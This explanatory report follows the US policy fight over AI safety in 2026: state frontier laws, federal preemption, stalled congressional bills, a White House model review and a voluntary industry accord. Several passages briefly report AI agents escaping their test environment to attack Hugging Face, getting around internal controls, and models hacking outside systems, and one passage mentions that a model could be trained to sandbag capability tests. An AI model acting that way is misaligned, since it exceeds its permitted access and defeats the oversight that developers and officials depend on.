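| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | By January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports | Yes, with deadlines that depend on severity | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

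State lawmakers estimated that these three states made up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). No large developer would want to give up that share, so the laws could influence how companies behave nationwide. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the laws "essentially a national framework".

These laws are mild, though. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the three later laws requires this. A company can also comply with California's law while disclosing very little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), of the research group LawAI, gave the example of Elon Musk's xAI, whose published framework described its precautions only in general terms. Bullock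 also expected Illinois auditors to compete to be the least troublesome, because the developers would choose and pay them.

### Forms of preemption

Congress can override state laws in several ways, and it can combine them:

- A full ban stops states from regulating AI at all, whether or not a federal rule replaces theirs.
- A time limit ends the override on a set date, after which states can regulate again unless Congress renews it.
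- A single-subject override replaces state rules on one matter, such as incident reports, and leaves other state laws alone.
- A federal minimum applies everywhere but lets states demand more. The minimum wage works this way.

A June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the three frontier laws. It would have let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards.

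Lawyers disagreed about how much else the draft would override. DLA Piper expected state chatbot laws to remain in force, because the draft did not override any rule about a product already in use. Bullock was less sure, because a company might have to change how it trains a model to comply with a child-safety rule for chatbots, and training counts as development.

He had a precedent in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs as cruel, and the Supreme Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from issuing. By the same reasoning, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan and Obernolte surely did not want that, and the example shows why a few words in an override clause could lose a bill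 so many supporters.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would override state laws that govern frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but it explicitly protects state child-safety laws and some others, Hashim reported.

The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill would also override state AI laws, Stan reported, but without a published text, nobody outside the talks could tell which ones. Cruz had pitched the 2025 ban, whose backers wanted to prevent a "patchwork" of differing state rules. Avoiding one could mean replacing three frontier AI laws or several hundred laws on subjects ranging from hiring to deepfakes.

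Anthropic had urged Congress in June not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic's own draft would stop states from imposing safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation rules on developers. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how businesses use AI, as Rijo explained in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

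### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule usually start with cost. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, called a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This argument is good for a small company that sells hiring software in 50 states and has to follow a different law in each. It is much weaker for frontier developers, which had large legal teams and only three similar laws to follow. A developer could probably write one framework that satisfied all three. An override limited to frontier laws would also not help the small company.

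Consistency is a better argument for overriding state laws. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a large state can effectively set rules for the whole country. If California required a 45-day wait before each release, people in Ohio would probably wait too, although they cannot vote for California's legislators. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026).

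The third argument is about national security. Federal agencies have classified information and weapons experts that a state's financial regulator lacks. They can also write detailed rules and update them. Under the June draft, for example, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for safety frameworks and rejected one as thin as xAI's. Bullock thought it was vital to start building this expertise in Washington before a crisis.

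These are strong reasons to have a federal law but weaker reasons to remove state laws. The Commerce Department could test a model for its ability to help design a bioweapon while California still required companies to publish a framework. An override is necessary only where a state rule interferes with a federal one, for instance by requiring a company to publish test results that federal officials want to keep secret.

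### The case for state authority

Replacing the state laws with a weak federal one could leave the country with fewer protections. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling" and called its override a "generational mistake".

In September 2026, Carson's side would have lost little from blocking existing state laws, since only California's was in force and it required little. The greater loss would have been the laws that states had not yet written. Bullock thought the draft's most important effect would be to block state laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expected AI to be more dangerous and legislators readier to act. A three-year override that began in October 2026 would have lasted until October 2029, long past the months for which Dario Amodei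 had forecast a possible disaster. States were also moving faster than Congress. Massachusetts was already considering a frontier bill, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI wanted to bring closer to the Illinois law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

An override could also leave a gap between the old rules and the new ones. The FRONTIER Act would not have required companies to publish federal frameworks until a year after it became law. If an override took effect on the day the president signed such a bill, even California's developers would have no duty to publish a framework during that year. Congress could prevent this by delaying the override until the federal duties began.

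Enforcement is harder to fix. A federal rule won't protect people if the officials in charge of it don't believe in the danger, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. One unwilling official matters less when several governments can act. The June draft kept some of this benefit by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, though they could not have changed them.

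State laws can be bad too. The Washington Legal Foundation recounted that Colorado lawmakers moved to replace the state's AI law with a narrower one after xAI sued and a court blocked enforcement. But a state can repeal a bad law without waiting for Congress, and other states can learn from it. A mistake in a federal law that overrides state laws applies everywhere until Congress corrects it.

### Who would accept an override

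Maria Cantwell and Blackburn had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the 2025 ban. Before that, Cantwell had called Blackburn's short-lived compromise with Cruz "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that protects internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. She was open to a national law, and said after the vote that the Senate now had time to write one that protected consumers. On September 9, 2026, she posted her concerns about the Senate talks on X. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the dispute as being about how far to go on safety.

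The 20 safety and consumer groups that wrote to the Senate on September 16 wanted federal law to set a minimum. In their letter, which ARI published, they wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They also asked Congress to let states add their own rules, which the FRONTIER Act would not do for frontier safety. Without that request, the quoted sentence could be read as accepting stronger federal standards in place of state laws.

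Republican senators could not assume that Republicans in their home states would support an override. The 17 Republican governors who opposed the 2025 ban do not appear to have sent a similar joint letter in September 2026, when there was no Senate text to protest, but several Republican states had laws or lawsuits to defend. Texas and Idaho had passed AI laws that Bullock thought the June draft would or might override, and Florida had gone to court to restrain OpenAI. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was a vocal critic of AI, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

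### Whether a compromise was available

In July, Bullock proposed a compromise he called "one-to-one" preemption. Congress would override state laws on disclosure, incident reports and audits for catastrophic risks, and create strong federal rules on exactly those subjects. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, and some other opponents of the June draft, would then support the bill or stay neutral.

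The FRONTIER Act came fairly close to this, yet safety groups were still asking for a federal minimum two months later. The August findings about the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings had probably led them to demand more. By October Hashim was arguing that stronger state laws were imminent and that Congress should respond with stronger bills than those of June and July. A group that expected California or New York to pass a tougher law in 2027 had less reason to give up the 2026 version.

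Anthropic promised to reword its draft bill, moving somewhat closer to the safety groups' position. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Federal rules would still replace state rules on disclosing tests and reporting incidents. Mowshowitz still considered this a bad trade, because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition.

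Disclosure and incident reports were the best subject for a deal, because the three states' rules already agreed on most points. Congress could have overridden those rules once equally strict federal ones were in force, let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, and left states free to require audits or off switches. Companies would have filled in one set of forms, and states would have lost very little.

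A narrow override would have satisfied people who mainly objected to the patchwork of state laws, but it would have offered almost nothing to those who wanted less regulation, including the White House, which had asked for a light-touch law and an end to future state rules. Cimino acknowledged that some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about any bill that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Those members would have had little reason to vote for a narrow override, and a broad one would have lost the support of Cantwell and the safety groups.

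## Finding votes and floor time: September 11 to the start of October

Even a bill that settled the dispute over state laws would have needed floor time in both chambers and enough votes to pass. In the three weeks after September 11, House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson for floor time, and three senators kept trying to finish a bill that could win enough votes. A fourth, Mark Warner, tried to avoid both problems by asking the Senate to pass his own bill without a recorded vote.

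### The letter to Johnson

On Friday, September 11, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter urging Johnson to bring the House back immediately. The House was due back on Monday anyway, so the more important request was that it "remain in session until Congress advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu had co-signed by that afternoon, according to *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026).

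Liccardo cited the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as examples of bipartisan proposals that deserved debate and amendment, but he did not insist on a particular bill. CBS News described the Democrats as wanting to delay the recess until lawmakers "pass" safeguards, but Liccardo used the word "advances", which a committee vote might have satisfied. He made this modest request in dramatic language, imagining children reading a "post-apocalyptic history" called "Why Congress Slept". That language was unlikely to persuade a Speaker who already thought the warnings overstated.

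Johnson's spokesperson did not comment to Solender, and no formal reply is on the public record. Johnson answered indirectly over the next few days. He said on television that he would call members back if there were a solution to vote on, and on Monday he told reporters that Congress "is not the expert on this subject", as Kight and colleagues reported.

Members usually work out a solution after they convene, by questioning experts and amending drafts in committee, and that is much harder when they are campaigning in their districts. But Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead Republican, also doubted that extra weeks in September would produce a law. His doubt deserves more weight than Johnson's because he wanted a bill to pass.

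House leaders cancelled the last two weeks of the session on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned, so they were not doing it to avoid the subject. By September 14 they had heard the warnings and could have restored those weeks, but Kight and colleagues found no sign that they planned to.

### The bill the House passed

Until Coxon's warning spread, politicians in Washington had mostly argued about AI's electricity use. The House spent part of its short week on that issue, passing the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on Wednesday, September 16. Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez voted against it.

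The bill is meant to stop data centers from driving up other people's electricity bills. State regulators would have to consider a federal standard under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, but could decline to adopt it. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, said the bill "does nothing to meaningfully address" the costs, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change states were already making.

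The bill's modest aims and months of preparation helped it pass. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved it 52 to 0 in June. Steelmakers had objected to an early version that covered other large users of electricity, and the committee won them over by narrowing the definition to data centers. The bill also drew on a voluntary White House pledge that more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had already signed. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, then pushed for a vote before members left.

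Members also faced an election. In a late August poll by the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, 65% of respondents said they would oppose an AI data center in their community. The bill's lead sponsors, Republican Gabe Evans and Democrat Kathy Castor, were both in close races. Johnson's office titled its announcement of the result *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), although nearly every Democrat who voted had also supported the bill.

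The vote left time for an AI safety bill, because suspension of the rules limited debate to 40 minutes. Johnson could have brought up the FRONTIER Act under the same procedure, which requires a two-thirds majority. If 420 members had voted, as on the Ratepayer Protection Act, it would have needed 280 votes. But no committee had approved the bill, and suspension would have barred floor amendments that might have satisfied Democrats who disliked its override of state laws. It would probably have failed, and a failed vote could have made it harder to revive.

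The House went home early that evening, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. Losing Thursday probably made no difference to AI legislation, since no AI safety bill was ready for a vote. The following weeks could have mattered more, because the Energy and Commerce Committee had the FRONTIER Act and could have amended it then, as it had amended the Ratepayer Protection Act in June.

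### The Senate talks

John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's new bill built on a bill on AI innovation and accountability that they had got through committee in the previous Congress. On July 30 Klobuchar said that they would advance the new bill "immediately" after the August recess, according to Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*.

For a few days in September, this looked possible. On September 10, Gold reported that people familiar with the talks considered the bill the only one with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. Thune later told Kight that Dario Amodei had phoned him before publishing his essay calling for a slowdown, and that they had discussed the bill. On the night of Saturday, September 12, hours after the essay appeared, Thune spoke to Klobuchar about the bill. On Monday he said he hoped to reintroduce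 it soon.

But the talks were already in trouble. By September 11 Gold was reporting renewed disagreement over how far the bill should go, after Maria Cantwell aired her concerns publicly. On September 15 Thune wondered whether the bill would get "any traction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, the majority whip, whose job includes counting Republican votes, told Roll Call that he did not see a solution that would get as far as a vote, citing the short time available and the Senate's other priorities. As Thune's deputy, Barrasso was partly predicting his own leadership team's choice.

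On September 29 Everett and Gold reported that the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement his committee could not mark up the bill before the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. Two months after Klobuchar's promise, it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

### What the senators disagreed about

Thune told Kight on September 23 that Democrats had two main objections. The first was that the draft made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, for companies to have their models tested before release.

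This was a serious gap if the draft still let the government block unsafe models, as unnamed sources had told Reuters earlier in the month. If a developer had declined a test, officials would have had to judge the model from the company's own evidence or send in auditors. A company with a worrying model would also have had the most reason to decline. Republicans could reply that compulsory tests would delay every release, even of models that nobody had reason to fear. The senators might have compromised by requiring tests only for models above a certain level of ability, or only when officials had grounds for concern.

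The second was Cantwell's demand that the Commerce Department write AI rules, which Thune thought would give the executive branch too much power. Compromise was harder here because a department either can issue binding rules or cannot, but Congress could have limited the subjects the rules covered or made them expire unless it renewed them.

The third difficulty was whether federal law should override state laws, and it depended on the other two. Cantwell opposed an override if the federal standard was too weak, so mandatory tests and binding rules might have made her more willing to accept one. Cruz, by contrast, wanted the override but distrusted a powerful regulator. A bargain was possible, but the senators would have had to settle all three points together.

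Meanwhile, Klobuchar was looking for more Democratic co-sponsors, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware. Cantwell had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations. Leaving her out may have made it easier to produce a draft, but she was the senior Democrat on the committee that would have to approve it. Getting her support in late September meant reopening terms the three negotiators had been discussing since the summer.

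### The lobbying

On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl report cited by IAPP. The same day, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and said the company wanted mandatory national requirements.

The 20 safety and consumer groups that wrote to the Senate a week later also wanted action, but they cared more about what a law contained. Following OpenAI's advice would have meant passing the best text available. The groups would have had senators reject that text if it overrode state laws and offered too little in return.

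Anthropic's part is less clear. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company had put the bill on hold, but did not say when this happened. The dispute may have caused the September stall or followed it. Both sticking points that Thune described on September 23 came from Democrats.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some other senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that agree to slow down together could be breaking it. Depending on its terms, an exemption might have removed one obstacle to the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wanted, but it would not have made any company take part.

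On September 15, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. The bill at least had a published text and a sponsor from each party, but it had been sitting in Cruz's committee for almost a year.

### Warner's request and Cruz's objection

Warner first planned to ask the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill on Thursday, September 24, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). He made the request on Tuesday, September 29, when the bill did not yet have a number. Cruz's objection was enough to block it.

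In an exchange reported by Roll Call, Warner said that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. He argued that Congress had to deal with safety first, or it might miss its chance to deal with jobs, national security and liability for what AI agents do. Andy Kim of New Jersey supported him, citing the incidents that companies had recently disclosed. Kim described the bill as one part of a broader approach that would "help us maintain control".

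Cruz said that he shared the concerns about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar. He gave several reasons for objecting:

- The bill would give the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".
- It did not deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws.
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
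- Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and both parties should be involved.

The last reason, that the process was closed, is the strongest. Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator and make companies wait 45 days before releasing a model, without a hearing, a markup or a chance to offer amendments. But Cruz was poorly placed to make that complaint, because companies and advocacy groups had seen a draft of his own bill that was not public, and as committee chairman he could have scheduled a hearing on Warner's.

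The China argument is weaker, because Cruz was negotiating rules for the same companies. His objection to the board's powers was a real disagreement about policy, similar to Thune's objection to Cantwell's proposal. If Cruz hadn't raised it, another senator might well have.

Warner probably did not expect his request to succeed, but making one takes only a few minutes, and an opponent who blocks it has to explain himself in public. Warner was up for reelection in November and had made AI policy central to his campaign, according to an Axios report cited by Duball. That gave him a political motive, though he had been pushing AI bills since July and said he would continue. Even if the Senate had passed the bill by unanimous consent, the House was not due back until November 9.

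### What the Senate did before it left

The Senate adjourned the next day. It had spent much of the second half of September on the college sports bill but found time for smaller measures. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that two other Warner bills passed, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the Internal Revenue Service. Thune had said the Ratepayer Protection Act might also pass the Senate before the election, though with a full schedule it would probably need unanimous consent.

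Senators mostly left with plans for AI safety. Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee would investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions, IAPP reported. In a Washington Post article on September 29, he also called for mandatory tests before release. Brian Schatz, Warner's co-sponsor, told reporters that the Senate should come back if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

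### Counting the votes

In September 2026, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats held 47, counting two independents who caucused with them. In the House, Republicans had won 220 seats and Democrats 215 in the 2024 elections. Deaths, resignations and special elections had since changed those totals slightly, so the House figures below are approximate. They are for a full House with every member voting.

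| Step | Votes needed | Democrats needed if every Republican agreed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passage in the House | 218 | None | 3 |
| Suspension of the rules in the House | 290 | 70 | 75 |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 7 | 13 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 70 | 75 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 14 | 20 |

Thune therefore needed seven Democrats to end debate on his bill if all 53 Republicans supported him. Klobuchar, Coons and Cantwell would have been three of them. He would have needed one more Democrat for each Republican who refused, or 17 in total if ten Republicans were opposed. This made each concession risky. Mandatory testing might have won over Cantwell and several of her colleagues, but it could also have lost Republicans who wanted light regulation.

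Warner's bill was much further from 60 votes. With every Democrat in favor, it would have needed 13 Republicans. Hawley supported mandatory testing but might not have voted for Warner's board, and even with his vote the bill would have been 12 short. Warner's best hope was therefore unanimous consent, though the chance was slim.

In the House, the FRONTIER Act needed only three Republican votes to pass if every Democrat voted for it, and it already had Obernolte's. But Democrats were not united behind the bill, and Johnson controlled whether the House voted on it.

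A veto would have made enacting an AI bill much harder. Even if every Democrat voted to override Trump, 20 Republican senators and about 75 Republican representatives would have had to join them, weeks before an election or soon after it. Both chambers had reached majorities that large before. The House had just passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3, and in 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws that White House advisers wanted. But neither vote required Republicans to oppose a president who had already vetoed the bill.

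### Why no bill passed

Lack of time explains little of why Congress did not do more. Once the House had left, the short calendar ruled out a new law before the election, but it did not prevent a hearing, a committee vote or the publication of a draft. The Senate sat for two weeks longer than the House and still did not produce a bipartisan text. Congress had also known about the attack on Hugging Face since July, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill dated from before then.

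The leaders' choices mattered more in the House than in the Senate. Johnson would not keep members in Washington without a solution, and his party's leaders did not use the session to look for one. In the Senate, Thune was more interested in passing a bill and had the power to schedule one, but none was finished. Giving less time to college sports would not have settled the senators' argument over whether AI companies should have to submit to tests.

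The immediate cause of failure in the Senate was disagreement over how binding the rules should be and who should write them. Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz and Cantwell were divided on those questions, but all four accepted some federal role in dealing with catastrophic risks. Legislators regularly settle disputes like this, but usually when both sides expect to gain from a deal. Some Democrats expected to have more power in January, and Republicans who wanted fewer rules could get what they wanted by doing nothing.

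Trump strengthened that second incentive. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A Republican who backed a binding law that week would have been publicly opposing Trump for a bill he might then veto. But after a private conversation with Trump, Thune told Kight that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails and was reacting partly to the "paranoia and noise" around the subject. Thune thought Trump preferred to let companies work out how to secure their own systems. If so, Trump might have signed a law built around voluntary testing, but he would have found the mandatory tests that Democrats wanted much harder to accept.

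## What the White House did instead: voluntary review and a signed accord

President Trump opposed new AI laws, but his administration took two steps on AI safety that did not need a vote in Congress. In August 2026 it introduced a voluntary government review of powerful new models, and on September 29 Trump and executives from six companies signed a page of safety commitments.

### Trump's objections to a law

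In mid-September, Trump wrote on social media that the alarm about AI was a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy," Roll Call reported. He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

Trump's use of the word "hoax" is hard to reconcile with what his government had done that summer. On June 2 he signed an executive order to set up the review, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Later that month the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company had to take both offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few "trusted partners"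 at the government's request. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that officials approved customers one by one. Trump may have been calling only the predictions of human extinction a hoax, and none of these measures addressed those.

His claim about existing powers is better supported, at least for models on sale. Without a new law, the government had twice in one month restricted who could use a frontier model. But it had no comparable control over what a company did with a model internally. In July, weeks after OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6, agents running on one of those models helped attack Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test. Officials can also make little use of criminal and regulatory powers until they know what has happened, and OpenAI had kept quiet about the hacked German website for weeks.

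Trump's position affected every bill because he could veto any of them and had already told Congress what he wanted. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarizes his legislative plan as overriding state AI laws and creating no new regulatory bodies. Mark Warner's AI Safety Board and the agency that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed would both have been new regulatory bodies. The FRONTIER Act was closer to what Trump wanted because it would override some state laws and give the work to an existing department, though under a new official.

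John Thune's view that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails deserves some caution. Thune told Kight on September 23 that he had spoken to Trump "a few weeks ago", so the conversation may have come before Trump's posts. He also needed senators to believe that his bill could become law. Still, on September 29 Trump signed an agreement that relied on companies to secure their own systems, which Thune had said was the approach Trump preferred.

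### The August review

The review begins with hacking ability. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the June order told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The process then has three steps:

1. Officials use the tests to measure a model's abilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
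3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who also get it early.

The government could have access to a model due out on November 1 from October 2, about two weeks later than under Warner's bill. Companies give the government early use of the model, but not the code, training data or weights covered by the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

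The order also rules out any reading that would create a mandatory license or approval. Under its terms, a developer could skip the review or release a model that had alarmed the testers. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that a company could hardly refuse to cooperate once the White House decided that its model threatened national security. Anthropic's experience in June supports her view. If companies take part because they fear an export order, the program is voluntary mainly in the sense that no statute limits what officials may ask for.

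In early August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared leadership of the program.

### What stayed secret

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework for the review on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through a draft at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to Fortune (2026), the public did not know which models the review covered, how capable a model had to be to fall under it, or who the trusted partners were.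 In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished.

Classifying the tests themselves makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses American officials worry about most. It is much harder to see why the start date or the general rules for choosing trusted partners had to be secret.

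Secrecy also helped the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Unlike OpenAI and Google, a small company that has not seen the threshold cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, so it cannot plan for a month's delay or tell investors whether to expect one.

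Even if run perfectly, the review would have covered only part of what Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei had warned about. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they would not test open-weight models for now. The tests also measure how well a model can hack, not whether it would do so against orders. The review takes place shortly before release, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which never reached that stage.

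The government also had a broader voluntary program, run by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. CAISI had had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to longform.social (2026), a site that reposted the news. The agreements covered research as well as testing before release.

### Senators' letters

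Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing, and senators from both parties made other requests of the administration. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked how officials evaluated models and on what basis they had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted clear public rules, written with Congress, instead of orders that kept changing.

On September 24, Indiana Republican Todd Young wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for formal discussions between the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, and AI developers and cybersecurity experts. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that he warned that attackers using AI could target hospitals and electric grids. The request was modest, since talks do not bind anyone, but Young made it seven weeks after the administration had declared its framework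 finished, which suggests that he thought the existing contacts were not enough.

Two Democratic senators had nearly the opposite worry. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described on October 6 a letter in which the senators asked how much influence the industry had over the unpublished framework. They had reason to ask, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent in edits to a draft.

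Both letters make sense, because officials need to talk to the people who build the models to write sensible tests, and outsiders can tell whether those people weakened the tests only if they can read the result. Publishing an unclassified version of the framework would have addressed much of the Democrats' concern without ending the conversations Young wanted, but the senators, like Schumer, could only make requests.

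### The accord of September 29

On September 15 Speaker Johnson, who wanted companies to regulate themselves, said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. They came two weeks later, and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with five chief executives: Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company while Sam Altman was speaking at its developer conference.

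The title is misleading. On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) pointed out that the new term in the accord simply means AI, not the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar wanted to ban. Trump also asked Congress to put the term into law. If Congress had agreed, a later statute on superintelligence would have needed careful definitions to avoid covering an agency's customer-service chatbot.

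The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company commits itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
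2. **An internal assurance team.** This team checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

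The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The accord's language about hacking reflects recent incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their tests. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it is broader than the August review or Warner's 45-day rule.

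But much of this was not new. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the signatories already followed several of the practices, and leading companies already had controls of the kind described in the first layer. OpenAI's agents got around such controls in July. The company had also already set up a board safety committee in 2024.

The assurance team might have made more difference, because a team responsible for checking every control might have warned the OpenAI staff who rebuilt the shared system in July about the agents' notes. But the company might not have listened. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside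 systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety staff is a sensible answer to that problem if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

The accord also leaves out most of what Amodei proposed on September 12. It does not specify what access the outside auditor should have or limit the pace of development. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

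### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, the accord can't be enforced. It imposes no penalty, and a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

The promise could still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a company whose public statements mislead them. A signatory that publicly claimed to hold independent audits but never held any would risk such action. But it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to maintain "robust" controls, because the accord does not define the word.

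According to Newsroom America's summary, a Newsweek commentary argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. That is true, but public promises still have some force, because journalists, employees and members of Congress can now hold six companies to commitments that their leaders signed by name.

### The accord compared with a statute

Like the accord, the FRONTIER Act relies on controls and outside audits. In the August review, government officials do the checking instead.

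| | White House accord | August review | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
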